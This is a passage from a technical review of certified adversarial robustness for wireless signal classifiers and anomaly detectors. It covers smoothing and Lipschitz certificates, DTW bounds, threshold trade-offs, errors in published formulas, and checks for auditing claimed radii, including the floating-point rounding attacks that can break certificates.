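Le and colleagues also sent images between two software-defined radios at 915 MHz. They measured an SNR of 27.4 dB from 300 probe transmissions, and a phase error below 5.4 degrees in 99% of measurements. They calculated error bounds for these conditions and sent ten images 30 times each. The worst error was 0.082, against a bound of 0.128. For each image, the largest observed error was between 38% and 65% of its bound.

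The proof shows that the error stays below the bound if the received symbols lie in the region. Three hundred transmissions cannot confirm this for every point in the region, but a single error above the bound would have revealed a problem, such as a mistake in the program, a deployed decoder that differs from the verified one, or a channel that moved the symbols outside the region. The test is therefore useful mainly as a check on the software and the channel model.

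If all 300 transmissions had been independent, finding no violations would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of transmissions exceed the bound. That would apply only to these images on this link. But the results for each image were almost identical across repetitions, so the test sampled fewer than 300 independent conditions.

An error below the bound does not prove that the symbols were inside the region either. By definition, about 1% of the measured phase errors exceeded 5.4 degrees, or two to three of the 256 symbols in an average transmission. The researchers also measured the phase error separately for each frequency, but the model with a shared h assumes one angle for all symbols.

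The gap between 0.082 and 0.128 does not show how loose the bound is, because ordinary noise rarely produces the worst case. A search for the most harmful disturbance inside the region would give a better estimate. The test provides no evidence about deliberate interference because no attacker transmitted during it.

Le and colleagues suggest that a receiver could recalculate its certificate whenever the channel changes, since one calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. But the calculation needs the original image and the transmitted symbols, which the receiver does not have. The receiver could repeat the calculation for stored reference images, but the results would not guarantee the quality of a newly received image.

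### How these methods compare with smoothing

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no deterministic certificate for a modulation classifier or transmitter identifier. The closest result was Zhang and colleagues' filtered classifier, but its certificate relies on random sampling. The searches did not cover the IEEE's library or the wider web, so a deterministic certificate may exist. Le and colleagues mention earlier proofs for networks that select antennas, predict mobile traffic and control transmit power.

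Without results on the same radio classifier, a comparison has to rely on the properties of the methods:

| | Lipschitz constant | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Large networks possible, but they need special training | Bounds often become useless in large or deep networks without special training | Any size, but the network must tolerate the noise |
| Norm | Usually Euclidean, others possible | Maximum, Euclidean and others | Euclidean with Gaussian noise |
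| Confidence | Certain if the calculation is correct | Certain if the calculation is correct | 1 − α for each certificate |
| Cost per window | One run of the network | At least one pass of bounds through the network per tested size | Thousands of runs |
| Structured perturbations | Usually a ball that contains them | Can represent linear structure exactly | Can restrict noise to a linear space |

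With a known Lipschitz constant L, a receiver that takes a million samples per second could certify every 128-sample window with about 7,800 network runs per second, instead of the 78 million that smoothing needs. The number of votes also doesn't limit the certified radius, as it does in smoothing. However, the radius depends entirely on how well the network can separate the modulations while keeping L small, which no one has measured for radio signals.

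An existing classifier trained in the ordinary way probably has too large a Lipschitz constant L for a good Lipschitz certificate, but smoothing can at least certify it at low noise levels. For a new classifier, a designer could limit L during training, use the quick Lipschitz radius for most windows and apply linear relaxation to those whose radius falls just short of the requirement.

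## Certifying an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector compares a score with a threshold, and that score often has no upper limit. For example, *SFPF* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks wireless devices for secretly replaced hardware. Its network turns measurements of a signal's polarization into 128 features. The anomaly score is the squared distance from these features to the average features of the nearest authorised device, with each feature scaled by its normal variation.

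### Two attacks, two guarantees

Let s(x) be the score of window x and t the threshold. To hide an anomaly, an attacker has to push its score down to t or below. To cause a false alarm, it has to push the score of a normal window above t. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, call these evasion and availability attacks. Each has its own guarantee:

- An alarm at x cannot be suppressed within R if s(x + δ) > t for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.
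- A false alarm cannot be induced at x within R if s(x + δ) ≤ t for every such δ.

The first guarantee needs only a lower bound on the score, and the second needs only an upper bound, so a certifier may be able to prove one for a useful radius but not the other.

Many false alarms occur without an attack. In *BARS*, a certification method for network-traffic monitors, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute some of them to training data that covers too little of the normal traffic. A certificate cannot prevent these false alarms, because the unperturbed score is already above the threshold.

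### Why count scores instead of votes?

The simplest approach treats "alarm" and "no alarm" as two classes and applies randomized smoothing to the votes. Wang and colleagues do this for Kitsune, which detects intrusions by measuring how badly a group of autoencoders reproduces the traffic. They add a different amount of noise to each traffic feature, so the certified region extends further in some directions than in others. They report the radius averaged over all features, which does not guarantee robustness at that distance. If a region extends 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the average is 1.0, but a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.1 may be enough to change the detector's decision.

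For a fixed threshold t, voting gives a valid radius, and the score-based method below gives the same one. But votes record only whether each noisy copy scored above or below t, so a window whose copies all score just above t gets the same votes as one whose copies score a hundred times higher. An operator therefore cannot use the votes to determine how far an attacker could move the score, or which alarms would remain at a higher threshold.

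Averaging the noisy scores keeps this information but gives poor bounds. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1,000 and the noisy copies of a window average 10. After a perturbation whose length equals the standard deviation of the added noise, σ, the smoothing theorem guarantees only that the average lies between 0.4 and 92. If the score has no upper limit, the average has no upper bound either, because a few noisy copies with enormous scores could raise it to any value.

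### Percentile smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem by replacing the average with a percentile, usually the median. The smoothed detector raises an alarm if the median score of the noisy copies exceeds t.

To find its radius, let q be the share of noisy copies of x that score at most t. These copies occupy some region of the input space. By the half-space argument behind randomized smoothing, a perturbation δ can raise the share in that region to at most

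Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The median stays above t as long as this share is below one half. The alarm therefore cannot be suppressed by any perturbation shorter than

R = −σΦ⁻¹(q).

If the 5th percentile of the noisy scores exceeds the threshold, q is at most 0.05. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645, the alarm is certified to 1.645σ. Similarly, if the 95th percentile is no higher than the threshold, no perturbation shorter than 1.645σ can cause a false alarm.

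The method also bounds the score itself. The median score of the attacked window always lies between two percentiles of the scores measured at x:

| Length of δ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 31st | 69th |
| 1σ | 16th | 84th |
| 1.645σ | 5th | 95th |
| 2.33σ | 1st | 99th |

These bounds are narrow if the detector gives similar scores to all noisy copies, whatever the highest score it could theoretically produce.

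The true percentiles are unknown, so the certifier estimates them by sorting the scores of n noisy copies. With 1,000 copies, the 30th lowest score is a lower bound for the 5th percentile at 99.9% confidence. The bound would be too high only if 29 or fewer copies scored at or below the true 5th percentile. The expected number is 50, and the probability of getting 29 or fewer is about 0.0007. The certifier therefore has to check that the 30th lowest score exceeds t.

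Chiang and colleagues' printed formula for the confidence of an upper bound is off by one position. With a single noisy copy, the probability that its score reaches the 90th percentile is 10%, but the formula gives 90%. The error hardly matters in their experiments, which used 2,000 copies and a percentile near the 92nd, but it is serious when every copy scores below the threshold. With the printed formula, the highest observed score then counts as an upper bound for practically any percentile, so the certified radius has almost no limit. The correct confidence that the highest of n scores is an upper bound is 1 − pⁿ, where p is the percentile as a fraction. For 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, this limits the radius to 2.46σ, the same limit as for votes.

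Chiang and colleagues tested smoothing on the detection of objects in photographs. It lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified average precision at a radius of 0.36 was only 4.2%. An anomaly detector should be easier to certify in one respect, because it returns one score, whereas they had to match lists of boxes between noisy copies of an image.

Anomaly detectors have a particular problem with added noise because the noise is itself abnormal. A detector trained on clean windows may give every noisy copy a high score, even if the original window is normal. The operator should train the detector on noisy windows or remove some of the noise before scoring, and then set the threshold using smoothed scores of normal windows. In the photograph experiments, omitting the noise-removal step cut average precision from 32.0% to 9.5%.

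### Distance from the threshold

If the score has a known Lipschitz constant L, the radius needs no sampling. A perturbation changes the score by at most L‖δ‖₂, so both guarantees hold within

R = |s(x) − t| / L.

An autoencoder A that reproduces normal windows well can score a window x by the norm of its reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖₂. If A has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation δ changes x by ‖δ‖₂ and A(x) by at most K‖δ‖₂, so the score's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + K. With K = 1, a threshold of 0.01 and a score of 0.03, the certified radius is (0.03 − 0.01)/(1 + 1) = 0.01. For a window of norm 0.088, that is a PSR of −19 dB.

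This bound can be too cautious. Suppose A keeps the part of the window that lies in a fixed linear space of normal signals and deletes the rest. The reconstruction error is then the deleted part, whose length has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the radius in the example doubles to 0.02, or −13 dB. No method could prove a larger radius, because an attacker can lower the score to the threshold by shortening the deleted part by 0.02.

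If scores cannot be negative, a normal window has a score between 0 and t, so this formula can never certify it against false alarms beyond a radius of t/L. Anomalies have no such limit because their scores can be arbitrarily far above t.

The formula fails for scores without a finite Lipschitz constant, such as the squared reconstruction error, which a small perturbation changes more when the error is already large. Taking the square root of both the score and the threshold fixes this without changing any decision. This also works for the squared distance that Huang and colleagues use, but a radius at their detector's input would still not apply to the received samples. The input is the ratio of two components of the received field, and a small change in the samples can change that ratio greatly when the component in the denominator is weak.

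*EcoDefender* (Jamshidi, Bellaïche and Abdul Wahab, 2025) states the Lipschitz rule for a detector of attacks on connected household and industrial devices. Under this rule, an alarm holds if the score exceeds the threshold by more than L, the score's Lipschitz constant, times the size of the perturbation. The rule is correct, but it does not certify this detector because the detector's score has no finite L. The score combines a squared reconstruction error with the output of an isolation forest, which splits the data at chosen values and measures how quickly a sample ends up alone. That output jumps when a feature crosses a split. The formula for L also treats the weights of the two parts as fixed, although a small neural network sets them for each input.

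A detector can instead be designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains networks with L = 1 whose output approximates the distance to the boundary of the normal data. The further an anomaly lies from that boundary, the more power an attacker needs to hide it. The paper compares these networks with an ordinary one trained for the same task, whose outputs quickly grew beyond 1,000 and did not indicate distance.

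### A certificate for distortions in time

Both methods so far measure perturbations by their Euclidean norm, which treats a small delay as a large change. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 differ only by a shift of one step, but their Euclidean distance is 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two sequences by letting a sample in one match several consecutive samples in the other. It uses the alignment with the smallest sum of squared differences between matched samples, and the DTW distance is the square root of that sum. The DTW distance between the two example sequences is 0.

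Liu and colleagues present their certificate as the first for anomaly detection in DTW distance. They use percentile smoothing to get a Euclidean radius r, then ask how small the DTW distance can be between the input and a signal outside the Euclidean ball of that radius.

Their answer uses the Keogh bound, a quick underestimate of DTW distance. For each time step, the envelope runs from the lowest to the highest value of x within w steps on either side. Only the parts of the other signal x′ that leave the envelope count towards the bound, because time warping could explain the rest. Liu and colleagues' lemma certifies every x′ with a DTW distance of up to

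e = the smallest Keogh bound of any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ > r.

Let Δᵢ be the gap between x and the further edge of its envelope at step i, let R = √(ΣΔᵢ²), and let M be the largest gap. If r is at most R, an x′ just outside the Euclidean ball may fit entirely inside the envelope, and e is zero. For larger r, the paper's theorem gives

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

#### The formula certifies too much

The printed formula does not follow from the lemma. For two samples with gaps of 1 each and r = 2√2, we have R = √2 and M = 1, so the formula gives √7 − 1, or about 1.65. But a signal that differs from x by 2 at each sample is at a Euclidean distance of 2√2 from x and lies outside the envelope by only 1 at each sample. Its Keogh bound is √2, or about 1.41, so the lemma certifies no more than that.

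The mistake is in the proof in the paper's Appendix B. It assumes that the smallest Keogh bound arises when x′ uses up every gap and leaves the envelope at only one sample, the one with the largest gap. Spreading the excess over all samples in proportion to their gaps gives a smaller bound. By the triangle inequality, an excess of length E allows a total perturbation of at most R + E, so the correct formula for r > R is simply

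e = r − R.

The two formulas agree only if one sample accounts for the whole gap. For 50 samples with gaps of 0.1 and r = 1.23, the printed formula gives 0.91 and the correct one gives 0.52. Appendix C presents another expression as a conservative bound for general norms, but it is even larger, giving at least 2.65 in the two-sample example.

The error affects the result as well as the proof, because the printed formula can certify signals on which the decision changes. For example, suppose a signal has 128 samples that alternate between 0 and 1, so that consecutive samples always differ by 1. Replacing each 0 with 1.1 and each 1 with −0.1 gives an altered signal at a Euclidean distance of 12.45 from the original. If r is just below that distance, the printed formula certifies a DTW distance of 4.28. This covers the altered signal, since matching each altered sample with the next original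 one shows that the DTW distance is at most 1.92. Yet a detector with a flat decision boundary just beyond r in this direction meets all the theorem's conditions and changes its decision on the altered signal. The corrected formula gives 1.13 and does not cover the altered signal.

#### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested three neural detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight benchmark datasets, including spacecraft telemetry and records of server load. The paper describes none of the datasets as radio recordings. By default, each window had 50 time steps, w was 4, and the detector scored 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5.

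The headline results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. COUTA faced an attack with a DTW budget of 1.0:

| Dataset | No defence | Earlier smoothing method | Liu and colleagues' method | Gain over earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 11.2 points |
| SMD | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 7.2 points |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 10.2 points |
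| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 18.7 points |

These figures measure performance under one tested attack. The attack budget of 1.0 was 6 to 18 times COUTA's average certified radius on these datasets, so the certificates could not have guaranteed the scores. The DTW calculation cannot explain the gains either, because it only assigns a radius to a decision the smoothed detector has already made. The gains must come from other differences between the two defences, such as the use of the median or the denoising step. The scores are also "point-adjusted", meaning that a whole abnormal stretch counts as found if the detector flags any point in it. This common practice generally raises F1.

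The certified results are more modest. On SMAP, a soil-moisture and telemetry dataset, COUTA had a certified F1 of about 0.5 against suppression at a DTW distance of 0.2, with σ = 1. This figure uses the printed formula, which contains a mistake, so the correct value may be lower. The mistake does not affect the share of windows with a radius above zero, because the printed and corrected formulas give zero for the same values of r.

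Some of the listed radii are also larger than 1,000 copies can certify. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, r cannot exceed 1.23, and the DTW radius cannot exceed r, but the paper lists maximum radii of up to 2.35, which would require about five million copies. At σ = 0.1, where the limit is 0.25, it lists a maximum of 0.47. Liu and colleagues print the same off-by-one confidence formula as Chiang and colleagues, and this formula could produce such radii if Liu and colleagues' program uses it as printed.

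Large radii are also weak evidence that a detector works. On a credit-card dataset, smoothed COUTA had an F1 of 0.003 and ranked normal points above anomalies more often than the reverse. Yet it had a nonzero radius on 99.86% of inputs, and its average radius was higher than on any other dataset.

#### Why I/Q samples may get a radius of zero

The certificate suits slowly varying measurements, whose envelopes are narrow, but I/Q samples can change completely within a few time steps. If a signal has constant amplitude and its phase completes a full turn within the nine samples that w = 4 covers, the envelopes of both I and Q span nearly their full range. Adding up the gaps then gives R of about 2.35 times the window's norm, so the Euclidean certificate would have to cover a PSR of more than +7 dB before the DTW radius rose above zero.

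Narrowing the warping range helps, but not enough. For an idealised BPSK signal with eight samples per symbol and abrupt phase changes, R falls from about 1.41 times the window's norm at w = 4 to about 0.71 times at w = 1. Even at w = 1, the Euclidean certificate must cover perturbations only 3 dB weaker than the signal.

Receiver noise alone can make the envelope too wide to certify a DTW radius above zero. At w = 1, independent noise makes R² at least twice the noise energy, on average. With 10,000 noisy copies of a 128-sample window, the certified radius is at least 14 dB below the added noise. A DTW radius above zero would therefore require added noise at least 17 dB stronger than the receiver's own. At an SNR of 10 dB, the added noise would have at least five times the signal's energy.

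Even with a better bound than Keogh's, a proof that starts from a Euclidean ball could not cover some small time shifts. Shifting a rapidly varying signal by one sample can move it far outside any realistic Euclidean ball while hardly changing its DTW distance. The method may still be useful for radio detectors that monitor quantities that vary more slowly, such as the average power in a channel every millisecond.

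### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold detects more anomalies and makes them harder to hide, but it also causes more false alarms and makes them easier to induce. If the score has Lipschitz constant L and the threshold t lies between a normal window's score s₀ and an anomaly's score s₁, their certified radii are (t − s₀)/L and (s₁ − t)/L, respectively. These radii add up to (s₁ − s₀)/L, so moving t between the two scores increases one radius by exactly as much as it reduces the other.

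Suppose normal windows have scores with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and anomalies have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Both follow normal distributions, L is 10, and the operator wants a radius of 0.02. Each score must then be at least 0.2 away from the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms without an attack | Anomalies detected | Anomalies certified against suppression | Normal windows certified against false alarms |
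|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16% | 98% | 93% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 2.3% | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| 1.6 | 0.13% | 84% | 69% | 98% |
| 2.19 | 0.00000015% | 32% | 17% | over 99.99% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, a receiver that checks 7,800 windows per second would raise about ten false alarms every second. The threshold in the last row reduces this to about one a day, but only one anomaly in six is certified at that threshold. Combining the scores of many windows before raising an alarm could improve this, but the certificate would then have to cover the combined score.

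With percentile smoothing, the operator can also choose what share of the noisy copies must exceed t to raise an alarm. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) discusses this choice for a system that flags unsafe inputs. Accepting a class with a small share of the votes gives a weak guarantee in ordinary classification, but requiring only a small share is the cautious choice for an alarm, because an attacker must then keep nearly all the copies from exceeding t.

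Suppose 95% of the noisy copies of an anomaly score above t. If the detector raises an alarm when at least half of the copies do, the alarm is certified to a radius of 1.645σ. Lowering the required share to 10% increases that radius to 2.93σ but shrinks the certified radius for normal windows. A normal window with 5% of its copies above t is certified against false alarms to 1.645σ under the first rule but only to 0.36σ under the second.

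A certificate holds only for the threshold used to compute it. Jamshidi and colleagues' detector can adjust its threshold to recent scores without human labels, so the certified radius of the same window may change from hour to hour. An attacker might raise the threshold by transmitting mildly unusual signals for long enough before sending the real anomaly. A certificate that an anomaly will trigger an alarm should therefore use the highest threshold the detector can reach, and a certificate that a normal window won't trigger one should use the lowest.

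Huang and colleagues set their threshold using only scores from authorised devices. This is sensible when no examples of replaced hardware are available, and it lets the operator control false alarms on known devices. But measuring the share of anomalies certified against suppression requires examples of anomalies.

### When the attacker designs the anomaly

An attacker of a modulation classifier usually perturbs someone else's signal, whereas an anomaly is often the attacker's own signal. A certificate may guarantee that no perturbation with norm below R can hide a recorded anomaly x, but the attacker can instead send an entirely different signal that serves the same purpose and scores below the detection threshold.

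In Huang and colleagues' threat model for hardware replacement, for example, the attacker may replace the antenna, the radio front end, the digital module or any combination of them, and tries to choose parts that resemble the originals. In the experiments, F1 scores were 87% to 90% at SNRs of 15 to 20 dB. A certified radius around the measurements of one replaced antenna would give no guarantee for a better imitation. The same applies to the detectors with L = 1. Only anomalies close to normal are easy to hide from them, but an attacker can design such an anomaly from the start.

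A radius around a recorded anomaly is still meaningful if the attacker cannot change the anomalous signal. In Gazit and colleagues' experiment, the manufacturer had fixed the drone's waveform, and the attacker used a separate transmitter to try to hide it. The guarantee against false alarms is also less affected, because it applies to normal windows, which the defender can record.

When the attacker designs the signal, the certifier has to cover every harmful signal. Covering them with balls around examples is infeasible if the attacker can use any waveform. For windows with 256 dimensions, covering all windows within a distance of 10R from a given one takes at least 10²⁵⁶ balls of radius R. Coverage becomes feasible if the harmful signals have only a few adjustable properties. For example, if an interfering tone has known strength but unknown frequency and phase, and the certified radius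 is a tenth of its norm (−20 dB), steps of 8 degrees in phase and 0.078 in frequency index are fine enough to place every such tone inside a certified ball. This requires 45 phases and about 1,640 frequencies, or roughly 74,000 certificates, which a computer could calculate in advance. The calculation leaves out receiver noise, which would use up the entire radius at an SNR of 20 dB.

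## Checking a claimed radius

A published radius depends on assumptions about the receiver, the sampling, the arithmetic and the attacker, any of which can be wrong. The order of the checks matters because better statistics cannot correct a radius stated in the wrong units.

| Check | Typical symptom of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Where does the radius apply? | The paper gives a radius but not the norm of the windows, or adds the perturbation after the receiver has rescaled the signal |
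| 2. Do the statistics support it? | Radii exceed the ceiling σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), or the shares of correct, wrong and abstained windows don't add up to 100% |
| 3. Is the computation sound? | An attack shorter than the radius changes the deployed model's decision |
| 4. What does it say about a received window? | The receiver treats a large radius as evidence that nobody attacked the window |
| 5. Does it cover the attacker? | The required distance between attacker and receiver is missing, or nobody can enforce it |

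### Where the radius applies

A receiver amplifies, filters, digitises and rescales the signal between the antenna and the model. A radius from randomized smoothing applies at the point where the certifier adds the noise, while a radius from the other methods applies at the input of the function they bound. The auditor has to convert the radius through every step between that point and the antenna.

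Rescaling each window to norm 1 hardly matters for weak perturbations. If the perturbation has ρ times the window's norm before rescaling, the bound from the threat model, 2 sin(½ arcsin ρ), limits its norm afterwards. For a PSR of −20 dB, ρ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1001. Going the other way, a radius R at the model's input covers every ρ below

R√(1 − R²/4).

For R = 0.1 the correction is about 0.01 dB, and even for R = 0.5 it is only 0.3 dB.

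If the receiver instead scales each window so that its sample magnitudes sum to 1, as the evidence suggests for RML2016.10a, the scaling can enlarge a small perturbation by a factor of up to √W ‖x‖₂, where x is the scaled window and W is its length in samples. This maximum is 1 for a signal of constant amplitude and 1.13, or about 1 dB, for a noise-like one. It rises to 2, or 6 dB, for a constant-amplitude burst that fills a quarter of the window.

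#### Gain control

Automatic gain control is a bigger problem. It measures the incoming power and adjusts an amplifier so that the signal fits the converter's range. The measurement often covers a wider band than the model's input and a longer time than one window. A strong signal in a neighbouring channel can therefore lower the gain even though a later filter removes all of that signal, and so can a burst that ends just before the window begins.

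If the gain changes by a factor c, the model receives cx instead of x, and the perturbation is

δ = (c − 1)x.

A 1 dB drop in the wanted signal's strength produces a PSR of −19.3 dB, and a 3 dB drop produces −10.7 dB. If a certificate covers perturbations up to −28.8 dB, a drop of 0.32 dB reaches that limit. An auditor can test for this by transmitting a strong signal outside the band and checking whether the strength of the wanted signal changes at the model's input.

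Rescaling the window after the last filter cancels c if the gain stays constant throughout the window, but it cannot restore the resolution lost when the gain drops. If a signal normally fills a 12-bit converter and a strong neighbouring signal forces the gain down by 40 dB, the converter's rounding error rises to about −34 dB relative to the signal. In the worst case it reaches −29 dB, which leaves almost none of a −28.8 dB radius for the attacker's in-band signal. A threat model that relies on filtering should therefore also limit out-of-band power.

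#### Spectrograms

Models that take spectrograms need a more difficult conversion. In the drone detectors that Gazit and colleagues attacked, the receiver computes the magnitude |S| of each cell of the spectrogram and converts it to

M = 10 log₁₀(|S| + ε),

where ε is a small constant. It then clips M to a fixed range and maps that range to values from 0 to 1.

Without ε and the clipping, the slope of the logarithm would grow without limit as |S| approached zero. Raising |S| by 0.001 increases M by 0.004 in a strong cell with |S| = 1, but by 3 in a weak cell with |S| = 0.001. To increase M by 3 in the strong cell, an attacker needs a thousand times the amplitude, or a million times the power. The same distance in the spectrogram can therefore correspond to received powers that differ by 60 dB, so a spectrogram radius has no fixed equivalent in power.

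The constant ε and the lower clipping limit do cap the slope, and this gives a worst-case conversion. Let m be the magnitude at the lower limit and B the width of the clipping range in units of M. The detectors split the recording into separate segments of 1,024 samples, and an unscaled Fourier transform multiplies lengths by up to √1024 = 32. They also receive three identical copies of the spectrogram, which multiplies lengths by √3. A radius R at the detector's input therefore guarantees a radius of at least

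R · B · m / (4.34 × 32 × √3)

for the I/Q samples. The faintest cells determine this value, so it is likely to be very small. Gazit and colleagues do not give ε or the clipping limits, so nobody could convert a radius for their detectors from the paper alone.

Smoothing avoids the conversion if the certifier adds the noise to the I/Q samples and treats computing the spectrogram as part of the base model. Li does the equivalent for network traffic by certifying a function that includes clipping the feature values and turning them into text.

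### Whether the statistics support it

The confidence bound must be computed from votes that were not used to choose the class. Choosing the noise level σ separately for each window also makes the results misleading. If a certifier tries five values of σ on each window and reports the largest radius, no single receiver has all the reported radii, because each σ defines a different smoothed classifier. A curve that takes the best σ at each radius has the same defect. The auditor should ask for one complete curve per σ.

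The votes must also be independent of each other. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. The certifier would get unanimous votes that don't predict the classifier's later behaviour. A radio receiver can break independence by accident. If batch normalisation, a common network layer, is left in training mode, it uses the average of all inputs processed together, so each noisy copy affects the answers for the others. An adaptive filter that keeps its state from one copy to the next causes a similar problem. The certifier should reset every such component before each vote.

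A cluster of radii at the ceiling is a milder warning. Li used 200 votes at α = 0.001, which limits the radius to 1.83σ, or 0.456 at σ = 0.25. The lowest median radius in that paper is 0.45, so the number of votes, rather than the model's stability, probably limited the radius for about half of the connections or more. These certificates are valid but don't show how much larger the radius could be.

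#### Abstentions and the confidence level

Certified accuracy must count abstentions as failures. If 410 of 1,000 windows are correct and have the required radius, certified accuracy is 41%. Excluding 120 abstentions from the total would raise the figure to 47%, and dividing by only the 700 correct windows would raise it to 59%. A model that abstains on every difficult window could score very high on either of these measures.

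With α = 0.001 for each of 1,000 windows, the probability that all the certificates hold may be as low as 37%, unless the certifier divides α by the number of windows. If the certifier drew independent noise for every window, a simpler correction is to subtract 0.5 percentage points, which lowers 41% to 40.5%, because we can be more than 99.9% confident that at most five of the 1,000 certificates are invalid.

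Neither correction accounts for the choice of test windows. With 1,000 independent windows, a certified accuracy of 41% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points as an estimate for new signals of the same kind. The margin is larger if many windows come from the same recording, because they share a transmitter and a channel.

#### Averages over signal-to-noise ratios

Certified accuracy averaged over the 20 signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) in RML2016.10a does not describe any real receiver. An average of 30% could mean 60% at the ten higher SNRs and 0% at the ten lower ones.

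The average can also hide useless certificates. At −20 dB, a classifier might give every window the same label. It would be right for one modulation in eleven and its votes would be unanimous, so its certified accuracy would be 9% at every radius up to the ceiling. If it did this at half of the SNRs, the averaged curve would level off at 4.5% or higher instead of falling towards zero. Also splitting the results by modulation reveals this.

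The definition of PSR also matters most at low SNRs. At an SNR of −20 dB, a certified PSR of −28.8 dB becomes −8.8 dB if the perturbation's energy is divided by the signal's energy instead of the whole window's. This can make the windows with the weakest signals appear the best protected.

### Whether the computation is sound

The proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. Their attack finds the direction of the nearest point on the decision boundary, moves the input almost the full computed radius in that direction, and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. In theory the attack should never succeed, but it did in up to 15% of attempts on a neural network for handwritten digits and in more than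 half on random linear classifiers.

Those figures rely on ordinary software to measure the perturbation's length, and that measurement is also rounded. With a guaranteed upper bound on the length, the attack still sometimes succeeded, but less often. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not always work, because the rounding error depends on the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up at every step.

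#### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Rounding can also invalidate a smoothing certificate, because adding noise to a number leaves traces of that number in the last digits of the sum. Voráček and Hein built a one-line classifier that looks for these traces by testing whether its input could be the result of adding noise to 210/255 (about 0.82). Noisy copies of 0.82 practically always pass this test, while noisy copies of 0 pass 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 0.82, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

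This classifier is artificial. On the ordinary image classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates as the usual one. The correction takes almost no extra time if the inputs lie on a fixed grid, as pixel values do. The output of a receiver's converter also lies on a grid, so the method should suit a receiver that adds the noise before any filtering or rescaling. Stored windows no longer share one grid if each has already been rescaled separately.

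#### Verified certifiers

Tobler and colleagues wrote a formally verified certifier, which is a program with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculations. They had found several faults in an earlier certifier, one of which is easy to test for. If an output's class scores were all equal, the earlier program certified it at any radius. A ReLU network without constant terms produces such an output for a window of zeros, so a silent channel would be enough to trigger the fault.

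Even when the certifier calculates exactly, the network it certifies still rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for errors in the verified program's certificates when the network runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For image classifiers trained in the normal way, the errors appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any perturbation of practical interest. In 16-bit arithmetic, these radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. They don't transfer directly to radio windows, which can have much smaller norms than images. But rounding errors are about 8,000 times as large in the 16-bit format as in the 32-bit format, so a certificate for a compact receiver that uses 16-bit arithmetic needs a separate check.

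The danger is greater when someone else supplies the network. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. Murray's search found a successful attack within that radius for 24 of the certified images. Two other networks with the same kind of alteration had 204 and 370 false certificates.

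Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the required margin. It rejected every certificate that his search had refuted and took milliseconds per image. A theorem prover has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it. The program handles only dense ReLU networks, so certifying a convolutional network such as VT-CNN2 would require extending the program or converting the network.

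#### The deployed receiver

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour only in a chosen environment. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect this, including ones that handle rounding carefully, because they analyse the network's equations and not its execution on a particular machine.

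Tools that check program code could in principle close this gap, but they are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 examples of neural-network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and an incorrect one on 3%.

For now, the auditor should run a strong attack on the deployed receiver, using its actual chip and number format, with perturbations slightly smaller than the claimed radius. One successful attack disproves a certificate that claims certainty. If the certificate is based on sampling, the auditor should repeat the estimate with more samples before rejecting it, because a small share of such certificates may fail by chance. The attack must target the smoothed classifier, not just the base model.

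### When the wrong class earns its own radius

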